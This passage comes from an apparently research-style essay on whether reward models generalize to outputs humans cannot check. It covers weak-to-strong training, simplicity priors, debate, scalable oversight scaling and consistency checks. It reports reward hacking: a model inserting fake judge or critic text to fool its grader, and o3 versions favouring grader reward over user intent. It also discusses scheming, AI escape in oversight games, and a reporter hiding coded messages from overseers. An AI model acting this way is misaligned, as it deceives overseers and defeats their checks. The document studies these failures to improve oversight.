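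The reward for a step is log 2, or about 0.69, if training raised the step's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, and −0.69 if training lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1. One larger model initially scored 56.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Training it to imitate a small model that scored 51.3 percent lowered its score to roughly 50 percent, while training it on the small model's change in probabilities raised its score to 63.1 percent.

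This is a large improvement, and the large model needed no answer key of its own. But the small model was trained with one, on math problems whose answers a computer can check. The method transfers a reliable signal from a small model to a large one, but it hasn't yet extended that signal to problems whose answers can't be checked.

### A judge that helped on one benchmark and not on another

A developer might hope to validate a judge on one task and rely on it for others. Lin (2026) tested this at Meta in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, using models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model being trained wrote four answers. A separate, fixed model called the verifier scored them without seeing the correct answer, and training favored the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

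On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, this worked. Accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the questions used in training and by 8.0 points on 300 new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 college subjects, Lin tried six combinations of model and verifier. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 on 200 new ones. That drop is only about three questions in 200, so it is safer to conclude that the gains did not carry over to new questions than that the training did harm.

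The verifier's mistakes were only part of the problem. When Lin replaced its choices with correct ones, accuracy still rose by only 0.8 points on new questions, compared with 6.7 on the training questions.

Lin separates the two causes by comparing directions. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of training data would push a model's parameters. F is the cosine of the angle between the verifier's gradient and the one that correct labels would produce on the same questions. T is the cosine of the angle between the correct gradients for the training questions and for the new ones. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Training on the verifier's choices is sure to help on the new questions, at least for a small enough step, if

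arccos F + arccos T < 90°

In a MathVista test, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78. The corresponding angles, about 40.5 and 38.7 degrees, add up to about 79 degrees, so the condition holds. In one of the MMMU tests, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, and the angles add up to about 140 degrees. That total doesn't guarantee that the verifier's gradient helps or that it hurts, but a direct measurement showed that the gradient pointed slightly away from the direction that would have helped.

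Calculating T requires correct labels for the new questions. If evaluators couldn't check the answers to those questions, nobody could tell whether the condition held. Developers would have to assume a value for T based on tasks they can check, but it is uncertain whether that value carries over to tasks they can't.

### Good behavior outside the training situations

Further evidence comes from studies that train a language model's behavior but don't test a reward model's scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data at OpenAI with health conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model outperformed one trained equally long on the usual data in 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on programming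 tasks. A version trained on conversations from many fields improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. When the researchers kept those conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on a sample of the evaluations, so the gains seem to have depended on what was rewarded.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on the kind of training example. They tested a model on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Training on dilemmas much like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in broader audits. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice improved both, using a small fraction of the data.

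In that study, Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples by their scores from Anthropic's own preference model, the reward model behind its RLHF training. These examples worked even worse than those chosen by a language model with written instructions, which had reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in such situations. Although the model was good enough to help train a leading chatbot, its scores were a poor guide in a setting where people could easily tell right from wrong.

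Transfer can also depend on what a model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of values, then gave both the same training in good behavior. The two models could still adopt different values. A developer who uses a successful training recipe on a new base model therefore can't assume that the result will generalize the same way.

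### Does the real boundary resemble the practice ones?

Even a long run of successes supports transfer beyond the real horizon only if that boundary is like the ones in the experiments. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the probability that the real boundary resembles the practice ones, s the success rate on boundaries of that kind, and u the chance of success if the real one is different. Then

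P(success at the real boundary) = q × s + (1 − q) × u

Suppose q is 0.6 and u is 0.3. With a success rate of 0.7, the result is 0.54. Raising the success rate to 0.95 increases the result to 0.69, and a perfect record would increase it only to 0.72. To raise it further, developers need evidence about q or u, and more experiments of the same kind provide little such evidence.

There is a good argument that q should be high. The evaluator's horizon depends on people and their tools, so an output beyond it need not differ in nature from one within it. The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, for example, was the same bug before and after an AI model found it. Horizons also move, and when a new tool or a finished experiment settles old cases, researchers can test how a reward model trained on the earlier labels would have scored them. Those cases were uncheckable when people labeled the training data,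 but they may still be easier than the cases that remain, since someone managed to settle them.

The real boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks could still be special for several reasons. One is the lack of human-written examples. People have written at length about US history, Python and competition mathematics, so a model may do well on withheld questions because it has read good answers to similar ones. For a new kind of ten-year research plan, there may be nothing comparable to read. Christiano suggested avoiding this problem by using a model that plays a game such as StarCraft but has read nothing about it. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks at which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

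Another is the kind of mistake evaluators make. Near the limit of what they can check, people may be fooled repeatedly in the same way, and such predictable mistakes favor a model that simulates its evaluators, as in the SmartVault example. Most of these experiments avoid the problem by using correct labels. Burns and colleagues used labels from a small language model, some of them wrong, but its mistakes may be harder for a model to learn than a tired reviewer's habit of trusting confident prose.

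A more basic difference is that somebody could write an answer key for every stand-in experiment. A reward model that tracked the approval of the best-informed people alive would pass all of these tests, like the improved simulators in the SmartVault example, so the tests can't distinguish it from one that tracks intent. They are still valuable because they can expose a reward model that tracks the approval of the reviewers who labeled its training data.

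Finally, most of these experiments measure average accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to perform well even in the worst case, because the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Developers wouldn't notice this exploitation on outputs they can't check.

### Which results would change the estimate

The most informative experiments would copy the features that might make the real boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks special. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders label the training data. Adults could then look at the cases the children got wrong. If the reward model's scores matched the adults' judgments on those cases, and larger models' scores matched more often, approval-tracking would become less likely. It would become more likely if larger models got better at reproducing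 the children's mistakes.

Researchers could also test how accuracy changes with distance from the labeled problems by setting several boundaries in one subject and withholding the labels beyond each in turn. If accuracy stays level as the withheld problems get harder, there is some reason to expect it to hold on slightly harder ones. A steady decline, like the drop in geometry from 29 to 13 percent of the possible gain, is a reason to expect lower accuracy beyond the tested range.

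Confidence in a reward model should also rise if it still gives accurate scores after a language model has trained against it, and if it succeeds on subjects missing from its training text. In each case, the researchers should settle their method before looking at the withheld labels. Developers will have no such labels for outputs that no one can check, so they can't use a method that needs them for fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues consulted the correct labels many times while improving their methods, but they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

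Failures on stand-in tests should usually count for more than successes, because the real boundary, past which no one can check outputs, is probably harder than the boundaries used in the tests. Suppose a reward model that would work past the real boundary has a 90 percent chance of passing a stand-in test, and one that wouldn't has a 60 percent chance. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the model would work should move to 60 percent after a pass or 20 percent after a failure. With these numbers, it would take four independent passes to make up for one failure.

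## Can the biases of training fill the gap?

Step 4 of the argument against behavioral tests assumes that the evaluators know nothing that links scores on checkable outputs to scores on uncheckable ones. But they know how they trained the reward model. Gradient descent has an inductive bias toward some of the functions that fit the labels. If that bias favors functions that track human intent, the labels and the training procedure together might settle whether the reward model tracks intent on uncheckable outputs, even though the labels alone don't.

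Appealing to the biases of training is probably the best reply to the argument. It works well against R′, the artificial model that reverses its rankings at the evaluator's horizon, but much less well against approval-tracking.

### No learner works without a bias

Suppose a reward model has been trained on labeled pairs of replies and must pick the better reply in ten new pairs. Those ten pairs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer keys. If all of the keys are equally likely, whatever the training labels were, then every method of picking gets five right on average, so continuing the pattern in the training labels works no better than doing the opposite.

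David Wolpert proved a general version of this in the 1990s, now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged evenly over all possible target functions, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data. An algorithm can beat chance only if some functions are more likely than others and its bias favors those functions.

In any kind of machine learning, the training data alone never determine how a model handles new cases. Reward models still beat chance on new checkable pairs, so their training must have a bias that suits human labels at least roughly.

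The theorem also gives a reason to be cautious about the reply, since a bias that suits one kind of problem can fail on another. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) find a similar limit in an economics paper, *Training for Alignment*. In their model, a principal trains an agent, such as a new employee, a child or an AI model, in some situations. The principal hopes that the agent's preferences will shift in a way that improves its behavior in the rest. If the agent's bias could take any form, this generalization has no value, and the principal does best to train where the direct benefit is largest. Training can be worth more than its direct effects only if the principal knows something about which biases are possible.

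### Simplicity as a prior

The usual candidate for a helpful bias is a preference for simple functions. Ray Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in the 1960s. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis h the weight

2^(−L(h))

where L(h) is the length in bits of the shortest description of h in some fixed language. Each extra bit halves the weight. To describe R′, one has to describe R, then the evaluator's horizon, then the instruction to reverse the sign beyond it. If the last two take only 50 bits, R′ starts with about a quadrillionth of R's weight.

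There is reason to expect neural networks to favor functions with short descriptions, even though gradient descent doesn't calculate description lengths. Suppose a network's parameters take n bits to write down, and a certain function depends on only L of those bits, so the others can take any value. Then 2^(n−L) of the 2^n possible settings produce that function, a share of 2^(−L). Even picking settings at random would therefore produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

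Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used small networks that give a yes-or-no answer to each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of them complicated. The networks' bias toward simple functions was strong enough to offset the much greater number of complicated ones. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing how they set the initial weights, the networks generalized worse on simple targets. The researchers could also predict fairly accurately which functions ordinary training would find, using the bias and the training data.

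So the reply has support, at least in networks small enough to study this way. But simplicity depends on the language of the description, as Goodman's example of "grue" and "green" illustrates. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation manual, but that amount can be larger than the difference in length between two rival hypotheses. For a reward model, the language is in effect whatever the underlying language model learned before it saw any human comparisons. Concepts it already represents have shorter descriptions than concepts it lacks.

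### Which rival is shorter?

This seems to favor intent-tracking. A language model learns to predict text about programs that crash, claims that turn out false and proofs that other people correct. It can predict such text better if it represents whether the program works or the claim is true. If it has an internal signal for quality, training only needs to connect that signal to the score. Approval-tracking seems to require much more, because it needs a model of what reviewers know, what they overlook and which habits of style impress them.

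But the language model's training text also includes many grades, product reviews, referee reports and comments on code, and to predict these the model has to represent what people notice. A signal for "a reviewer would like this" may therefore be as easy to read from the model's internal state as one for "this is good". Suppose that state consists of 4,000 numbers, and each signal is a weighted sum of them. If each weight takes two bits to specify, either signal takes 8,000 bits, so neither has a shorter description.

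Quality might even be the harder of the two signals to infer. In ordinary text, they differ only where someone has found an error that others missed. In experiments by Clymer and colleagues, reward models gave high scores to common misconceptions, which shows that training can tie the score to the wrong signal.

I don't think anyone can currently say which description is shorter in a given language model, because there is no standard way to measure description length. The comparison also depends on how well the two fit the labels, and they may not fit equally well.

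### How label errors add up

Bayes' rule combines simplicity and fit in a single sum:

total cost of h = L(h) + the sum over all labels of −log₂ P(label if h is true)

The hypothesis with the lower total is the more probable one, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favor.

Suppose developers have 100,000 comparisons, and one label in ten, at random, goes against the evaluator's own considered opinion. Each rival therefore assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts. Encoding a label takes 0.15 bits if it matches the prediction and 3.32 bits if it doesn't, a difference of 3.17 bits.

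In 99 percent of the pairs, the evaluators' considered opinion is correct. Both rivals expect the same label there and pay the same. In the remaining 1,000 pairs, something predictably fools the evaluators, such as a confident tone. Approval-tracking expects the mistaken label and gets it nine times out of ten, so on average it saves

0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.54 bits per pair

or about 2,540 bits in total. Intent-tracking could reduce its losses by being slightly less confident everywhere, but that recovers only about 50 bits. To win, its description would have to be some 2,500 bits shorter, which is roughly the information in 300 characters of plain text.

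The saving grows with the amount of data, while the description lengths stay the same:

| Comparisons | Share with predictable mistakes | Bits saved by approval-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 254 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 2,536 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 25,359 |

If intent-tracking is 1,000 bits shorter, it wins only in the first two rows. At an error rate of 1 percent, the two tie at about 39,000 comparisons. More labels from the same evaluators can therefore make the outcome worse. Cleaning the data helps, since halving the predictable mistakes halves the saving, but developers can remove only the mistakes somebody notices.

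A reward model that tracks quality with a few corrections, such as a bonus for confidence and another for length, may be more probable than one that tracks only intent or one that fully tracks approval. Suppose three corrections take 200 bits each to specify and together account for 90 percent of the predictable mistakes. They save about 2,280 bits and add 600, a net saving of 1,680 over plain intent-tracking. Full approval-tracking saves 2,540 bits and adds 1,000, a net saving of only 1,540. With these numbers, the most probable reward model mostly follows quality but overrates confident and long-winded replies. That might be harmless for ranking a few ordinary answers, but a language model that trains against the scores could learn to give such replies to raise its scores.

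Real training only approximates Bayes' rule, and developers usually stop it long before the model has fitted everything it could. Stopping early gives simplicity more weight relative to the labels. The weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI are consistent with this, since large models often began to copy their supervisor's mistakes only later in training. But stopping early also means the model learns less from the correct labels than it could have.

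### Changing the bias on purpose

Developers can change the bias of training by adding a penalty, called a regularizer, for some property of the model other than its errors. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Because they assumed perfect labels, even a small penalty could determine which of the two training produced. If the labels contained predictable mistakes, the simulator would fit them better, and the penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh that advantage.

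Christiano and colleagues first considered penalizing complexity. A human simulator has to model how people reason about the vault, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Weight decay, a standard technique that pushes a network's parameters toward zero, is one way to apply such a penalty. Their counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields. Translating from fields to the number of people in the room could require an enormously long procedure, whereas the human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. They admit that this example isn't very realistic, but add that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

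A penalty on computation time might favor the translator, because the simulator must repeat a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up could also be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, and a person's reasoning about the training cases might be quick. Hard puzzles don't necessarily separate the two, because neither reporter can find an answer that depends on, for example, an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues were still more hopeful about this penalty than about one on complexity, because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which translation would be reliably faster.

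They also considered penalizing a reporter for answering late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it might still be stolen. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to believe it is will answer earlier than the honest one.

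Another idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some other task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers about hidden events should help more than answers that reflect a person's mistaken beliefs. According to the Alignment Research Center, many of the prize-winning proposals in its contest were of this type.

A dishonest reporter can hide information in its answers. If asked 20 yes-or-no questions that people can't answer, it could ignore the truth and use its replies as a 20-bit code for whatever the second AI needs. Some entrants tried to block this by restricting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. But people's observations always leave some facts open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and a reporter could choose among consistent stories to send its message. Whether someone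 has tampered with the camera is one of those open facts. The Center regarded the reporter's ability to do this as a further pessimistic assumption, since such a code might be too hard to compute in practice.

Christiano and colleagues thought several of these penalties made the bad reporter's job harder, and in 2021 they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle. But the penalties don't apply directly to ordinary reward models. Developers often use weight decay, but a standard reward model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each score, so training doesn't favor computing less. A second AI could also learn very little from its single score.

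### How much does counting matter?

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, examines a different argument, based on counting the possible outcomes of training. A very wide range of goals could motivate such behavior, whereas an AI that is good for the intended reasons must have goals of a particular kind. If training picks out one of the many goals that lead to good behavior in training, that goal seems more likely to come from the wider range. Carlsmith gives some weight to a loose version of this argument, without claiming that every goal is equally probable.

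Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks often do well on new data. So we can't conclude anything from the number of bad outcomes unless we know how much weight training gives each one.

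This objection is decisive against a naive count of functions. For 1,000 uncheckable pairs, there are 2^1000 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely correct. The same is true of 1,000 new checkable pairs, yet reward models do much better than chance on those.

One can repair the argument by counting parameter settings or by weighting each outcome by its simplicity, but then the number of versions matters very little. There may be many versions of approval-tracking, such as following the average labeler, the most careful labeler or a labeler with a debugging tool. If there are eight and each takes three bits longer to describe than the plain version, their combined weight equals that of the plain version, since 8 × 2^(−3) = 1. Even a million equally simple versions would add only 20 bits to the case for approval-tracking, while predictable label errors added more than 2,500 bits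 in the example above.

A preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily single out one motivation, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several simple motivations, including seeking reward, could do as well as possible in training, and that there is no special reason to expect reward-seeking over the others. The essay also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, especially since some training techniques help well-intentioned motivations score nearly as well.

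### Which traits does reinforcement learning favor?

Recent work has started to replace such arguments with measurements, mostly on language models in reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits spread in training according to the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies that output's probability. For any trait that one can see in the output itself,

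change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50 to 55 percent. The increase is the same whether the reward was for agreement or for something that tends to accompany it.

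To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. Working out the answer would have earned more reward, but following the suggestion was presumably easier for a model of that size to learn. The equation accounted closely for the change. But it describes how a trait spreads, and developers can't use it alone to predict which traits will accompany reward.

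Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, a strategy of reasoning about reward can dominate after training no matter how improbable it was at the start, if the training is diverse enough.

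Suppose training consists of 20 updates, and each one doubles the weight of whatever earned the reward. If all 20 updates happen in one environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards both double in weight 20 times, so their relative weight doesn't change. With ten environments and two updates in each, each local habit doubles only twice, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times. Its weight relative to each habit grows by a factor of 2^18, or about 260,000.

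Developers fit reward models to labels directly, so these results may not carry over. If the same logic holds, labels from many subjects should favor a general rule over a collection of local ones like "longer history essays are better". But tracking intent and tracking approval are both general rules, and labels from every subject support both. Varied labels could therefore make a reward model more likely to follow one of the two without affecting which one.

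The evidence also varies between training runs. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, more often did what they had learned their grader would reward than what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find it. The replication was a course project on one model, and the two training runs differed in many ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

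### Same labels, different reward models

The most direct evidence about reward models comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained reward models on the same human preferences and varied only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the initial weights. Some models differed in the seed used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, and others differed only in the seed used for the later training on preferences.

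The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs like those in training. Their scores differed much more on outputs from a language model that had been optimized for a high score. Training a language model to score higher on one reward model often raised its score on another, trained on the same data, only slightly or not at all. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem, especially when they had different pretraining seeds, which suggests that pretraining had shaped how each of them generalized.

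The bias of training was not enough to settle the answer for these models. They had the same architecture, labels and training method, yet changing an arbitrary number changed their scores on unfamiliar outputs. When two of them ranked a pair of outputs differently, at least one must have been wrong.

Averaging the reward models helped, so a defender of the reply would be partly right to say that their disagreements were scattered errors around a common tendency to track intent, and that averaging would remove them. But some errors survived because all the reward models shared them. In one task, they all favored answers in the form of a list, and the language model learned to write lists. Every run can share a bias toward the wrong thing, so agreement among reward models wouldn't show that they track intent. People could at least see the lists and judge whether they helped, but on outputs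 no one can check, nobody could tell whether the models shared an error or an insight.

### An empirical claim about one procedure

The reply refutes the claim that nothing could ever link checkable and uncheckable outputs. Anyone with good evidence about how training generalizes can reject step 4. The remaining question is then empirical rather than logical, since it concerns whether this procedure, applied to this language model with these labels, produces a reward model that tracks intent beyond the horizon.

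Every part of that claim matters. The result of the bits calculation changed with the number of labels and the rate of predictable mistakes, and the results of the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues changed with the pretraining seed. The general finding that neural networks prefer simple functions is well supported, but it is therefore too weak to justify the claim.

Better evidence would show how much simpler one rival rule is than the other for a particular model, or how often its labelers make the same mistake. Researchers can estimate how often labelers share a mistake by having experts relabel a random sample, though only for mistakes the experts can recognize. If someone starts with odds of 5 to 3 in favor of intent-tracking, and then learns that 1 percent of 100,000 labels contain mistakes a model could easily predict, they should lower those odds unless they also have evidence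 that intent-tracking is much simpler.

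## Can better tests bring the difference into view?

Besides studying how training generalizes, developers can help evaluators check more outputs, or design tests on which a reward model that tracks human intent would score differently from one that tracks evaluators' approval. Some of these tests don't require anyone to know the right answer.

### Giving the judge a critic

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge who may know less than they do. If one system says a program is correct, its opponent can point to an input that makes the program fail. The judge might never have found that input, but can easily try it. If debate lets the judge reliably check outputs that used to be too hard, a reward model that tracks the unaided judge's approval should fail on some of them.

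*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes a weak judge's reward labels more accurate. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about transforming grids. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, decided whether it agreed and argued its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

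The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing incorrect ones. If 70 percent of answers were correct, a judge who approved everything would score 70 percent on plain accuracy but only 41 percent on macro-F1.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
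| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Approving wrong answers is the more important error to reduce, because a language model in training learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of rebuttal.

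Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less of their own checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had verified the answer itself 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one.

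Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They suggest that developers check whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. But that check requires correct answers, which no one has for ten-year research plans, so developers would have to assume that the critic's advantage on programs and puzzles carries over to them.

### Debate under training pressure

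A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once a language model is trained to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker language model served as the judge and supplied the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

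Without a critic, the model in training learned to fool the judge by inserting text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent.

In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted the answer, the answerer earned r and the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3 percent. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

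This worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which answers became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

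In a further experiment, they trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Some outputs may therefore remain impossible to check even when an assistant knows what is wrong with them, because the evaluator can't tell a good objection from a bad one.

### When the overseen system pulls ahead

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent. In Debate, the overseer judges which debater is right. In Backdoor Code, it looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

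The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the formula for chess ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher:

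| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, in the main debate test, stronger models were better judges, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judges.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages had an 80 percent chance of success, all three would succeed only 51 percent of the time.

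The games are simple, and the opponents misbehaved only because they were prompted to, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the trend matters for reward models because, if systems improve faster than their overseers, the share of outputs that anyone can check may shrink even as evaluators get better.

### Scores that contradict each other

Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting past the group stage. We can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing how the tournament will end, because a team has to get past the group stage to win.

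In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method. A tester finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown, and then looks for outputs that break that relation. They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Rotating or mirroring certain boards shouldn't affect who is winning, but in rare cases it changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points. A search designed to find such errors found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did.

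Reward models fail simpler checks. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better, such as paraphrasing both replies or adding typos. Some changes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models below chance. In the original mathematics items, the correct reply always gave its final answer in one format and the incorrect reply in another. When the researchers swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

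Consistency checks can also expose R′, the artificial reward model that reverses its rankings beyond the evaluator's horizon. Suppose someone removes the control group from a ten-year research plan that needs one. People may be unable to judge either version, but they know the change made the plan worse. If R drops from 1.5 to 1.0, R′ rises from −1.5 to −1.0, which exposes R′ because it scores the worse plan higher. The original argument covered only tests on checkable outputs, so it didn't rule out this test, in which people can check the comparison without being able to check either output.

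A reward model that tracks approval passes this test, because evaluators also approve less of the plan without its control group. Its scores are inconsistent only where the evaluators' judgments are. If evaluators consistently overlook one kind of vulnerability, the model's scores can be fully consistent without ever reflecting it.

Developers can even train for consistency without improving accuracy. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

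loss = (score − label)² + α × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

The second term doesn't contain the label, and a model that gave every reply the same score would reduce it to zero. In practice, the penalty cut the accuracy lost to the alterations on ordinary chat items from 15.3 points to 7.9, though accuracy on the original items fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. The researchers stress that developers need a measure of quality alongside any measure of consistency.

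Passing one check may be weak evidence of passing others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider both a question and its opposite before making a forecast. Serious contradictions between its forecasts for the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of cases, but contradictions between its forecasts for paraphrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

### Flaws that only the tester knows about

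A tester can separate approval from quality by creating an output whose flaw ordinary evaluators would miss. Engels and colleagues generated such cases for Backdoor Code. A model inserted a flaw into a working program and supplied an input that triggered it. The altered program had to pass its original tests but produce a wrong result on that input, which proves the flaw is real even if every reviewer misses it.

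Developers could test a reward model by having it score the original and altered programs without the trigger. They would first need to confirm that reviewers like those who labeled the training data can't tell the two apart. If the model reliably scores the original higher, it isn't just tracking those reviewers' approval. If neither program reliably scores higher, the model may be tracking approval, or it may be unable to detect the flaw.

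The two versions must not differ in any other noticeable way. In RewardBench's mathematics items, for example, a reward model could pick the correct reply partly by its format. A model could likewise learn that tampered programs tend to contain an odd variable name, and pass the test without recognizing vulnerabilities. Planted flaws may also be too easy to spot. Engels and colleagues note that many of their backdoors would be obvious to people.

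Testers also need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the evaluators. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a small public reward model disagreed with human choices on 26 percent of the pairs in a large preference dataset. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone made such disagreements more likely, which suggests that tone affected the scores. But the researchers treated the human choices as correct. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with people both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 34 percent of the time, so some of those choices may have been labeling mistakes. Without an independent standard, testers would count a reward model as wrong even when it was right and its labelers were mistaken.

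Testers can plant only flaws they understand, so a reward model could catch every planted flaw and still miss a kind that nobody has discovered.

### Waiting for the outcome

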